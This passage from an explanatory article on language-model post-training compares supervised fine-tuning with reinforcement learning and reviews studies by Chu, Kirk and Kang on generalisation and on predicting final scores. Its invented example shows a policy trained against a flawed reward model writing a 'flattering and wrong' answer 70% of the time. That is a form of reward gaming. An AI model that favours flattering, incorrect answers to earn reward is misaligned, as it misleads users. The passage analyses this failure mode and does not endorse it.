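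The invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the base model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.65 and 0.05, and that the reward model again scores them 2, 0, −1 and 4. These are the optimal policies with β at 1, starting from each model and using it as the reference:

| Answer | From the SFT model | From the base model |
|---|---|---|
| A, clear and correct | 65% | 19% |
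| B, correct but in textbook language | 31% | 5% |
| C, drifts into another question | 2% | 6% |
| D, flattering and wrong | 2% | 70% |

The reward model makes the same mistake in both cases, but it did little harm after SFT, which had made D very rare. The base model writes D 50 times as often. The developer could correct the score for D by collecting comparisons of the base model's own answers, but labelers would then spend much of their time ranking lists of questions.

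An automatic check of the physics would reject D from either starting point, but it would score A and B the same, so a policy trained from the base model would still write B twice as often as A. R1-Zero had a similar problem, because a check on the final answer didn't reward the model for writing clearly. Verifiable rewards can make SFT unnecessary for what they check, but they provide little evidence about tasks where quality depends on the reader.

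### Whether SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises

Some researchers think SFT is harmful. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules could be changed. In one, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved performance under both rules, while SFT made performance under the new rule worse.

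A plausible explanation for this result is that when every demonstration counts a king as 10, a model can reduce its loss by learning that value regardless of the prompt. Reinforcement learning under the same rule also rewards this shortcut, but it may change the model's existing behaviour less directly because the model writes the answers itself.

Even in this study, reinforcement learning failed without some SFT first, because the starting model followed the required format so poorly. The title is therefore stronger than the finding, which concerns the effects of continued training on narrow demonstrations.

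Results from broader demonstrations, however, suggest that SFT can do more than memorise. According to Ouyang and colleagues, earlier research consistently found that fine-tuning a model on many language tasks, each with instructions, improves its performance on tasks left out of the training. LIMA could also hold a conversation even though its fine-tuning examples included no dialogues.

Kirk and colleagues' experiments don't support a simple division between SFT and RLHF either. RLHF gave better answers than SFT on unfamiliar inputs, but much of that lead was also present on familiar ones. RLHF's performance fell much less than SFT's only on the hardest change of task. Kirk and colleagues used a learned reward, whereas Chu and colleagues used rules that checked the answer, so the two studies also tested different kinds of reinforcement learning.

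The strongest evidence is that demonstrations following a single rule can teach a model to ignore changes to that rule, and that varied demonstrations reduce this risk. Reinforcement learning seems safer when the demonstrations are narrow, but its results on other kinds of unfamiliar input are mixed.

### Whether a better SFT model gives a better final model

Developers often choose the SFT model with the highest test scores and give it to the reinforcement learning team. Ettinger and colleagues used their test suite this way to find candidates for Olmo 3, then tried them by hand. This practice relies on the better SFT model still being better after reinforcement learning.

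Kang and colleagues tested whether scores after SFT predict final scores, using hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters and more than a million GPU hours. They trained the models with SFT on worked solutions, then with reinforcement learning using GRPO and automatic checks, and measured average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks. In one set of runs with Llama 3 8B, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the final score (R² = 0.43). This correlation is useful, but too weak to choose reliably between similar candidates.

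In the failures, repeating the same demonstrations for more epochs kept improving the SFT score after the final score, measured after reinforcement learning, had stopped improving. For the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo, the SFT score rose for up to four epochs, while the final score levelled off after two. For Qwen3-4B, more SFT on the same data made the final score worse. The SFT models scored far above the base model before reinforcement learning, but starting reinforcement learning from the base model would have given a better final score.

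The benefit of using more demonstrations instead of more epochs can depend on the base model. The extra demonstrations helped Mistral NeMo both before and after reinforcement learning. With Qwen3, they raised the SFT score substantially but made no difference to the score after reinforcement learning.

Selecting easy data caused a similar problem. Training on the shortest worked solutions raised SFT scores faster than training on a random selection, because the short solutions resembled what the model already wrote. After reinforcement learning, the models trained on short solutions did significantly worse. In most experiments, repeating half of the examples for two epochs beat training on all of them for one epoch, both before and after reinforcement learning.

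Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One is accuracy over many attempts, which measures the model's coverage. Suppose two SFT models face the same two problems. The first always solves one and never solves the other, so its first-attempt accuracy is 50%. The second solves each problem 30% of the time. Its first-attempt accuracy is lower, but it has a 99.7% chance of solving either problem at least once in 16 attempts, so reinforcement learning can find a correct answer to both. The first model would never get a reward for the problem it can't solve, and it has nothing left to learn from the one it always solves.

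The other predictor is the loss on demonstrations kept out of training. It is a poor measure of a model's current quality, but it can reveal a lack of variety in the model's outputs, which limits how much reinforcement learning can improve them. Kang and colleagues found that models with sharply rising loss gained less from the next stage, and they suggest ruling out any candidate that has both a lower score and a higher loss than another.

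Predictions from these two measures had an R² up to 0.5 higher than predictions from SFT scores. OpenAI started InstructGPT's reinforcement learning from a model trained for only two epochs, which fits the finding about repeated data, though it isn't clear that OpenAI chose two epochs for that reason.

All of Kang and colleagues' final scores come from maths, where an automatic check could reward a correct solution however unusual it was. With a learned reward model, variety in the SFT model's answers would help training find better answers, but more of the answers would be unlike those in the comparisons it was trained on, and the reward model might score them wrongly.
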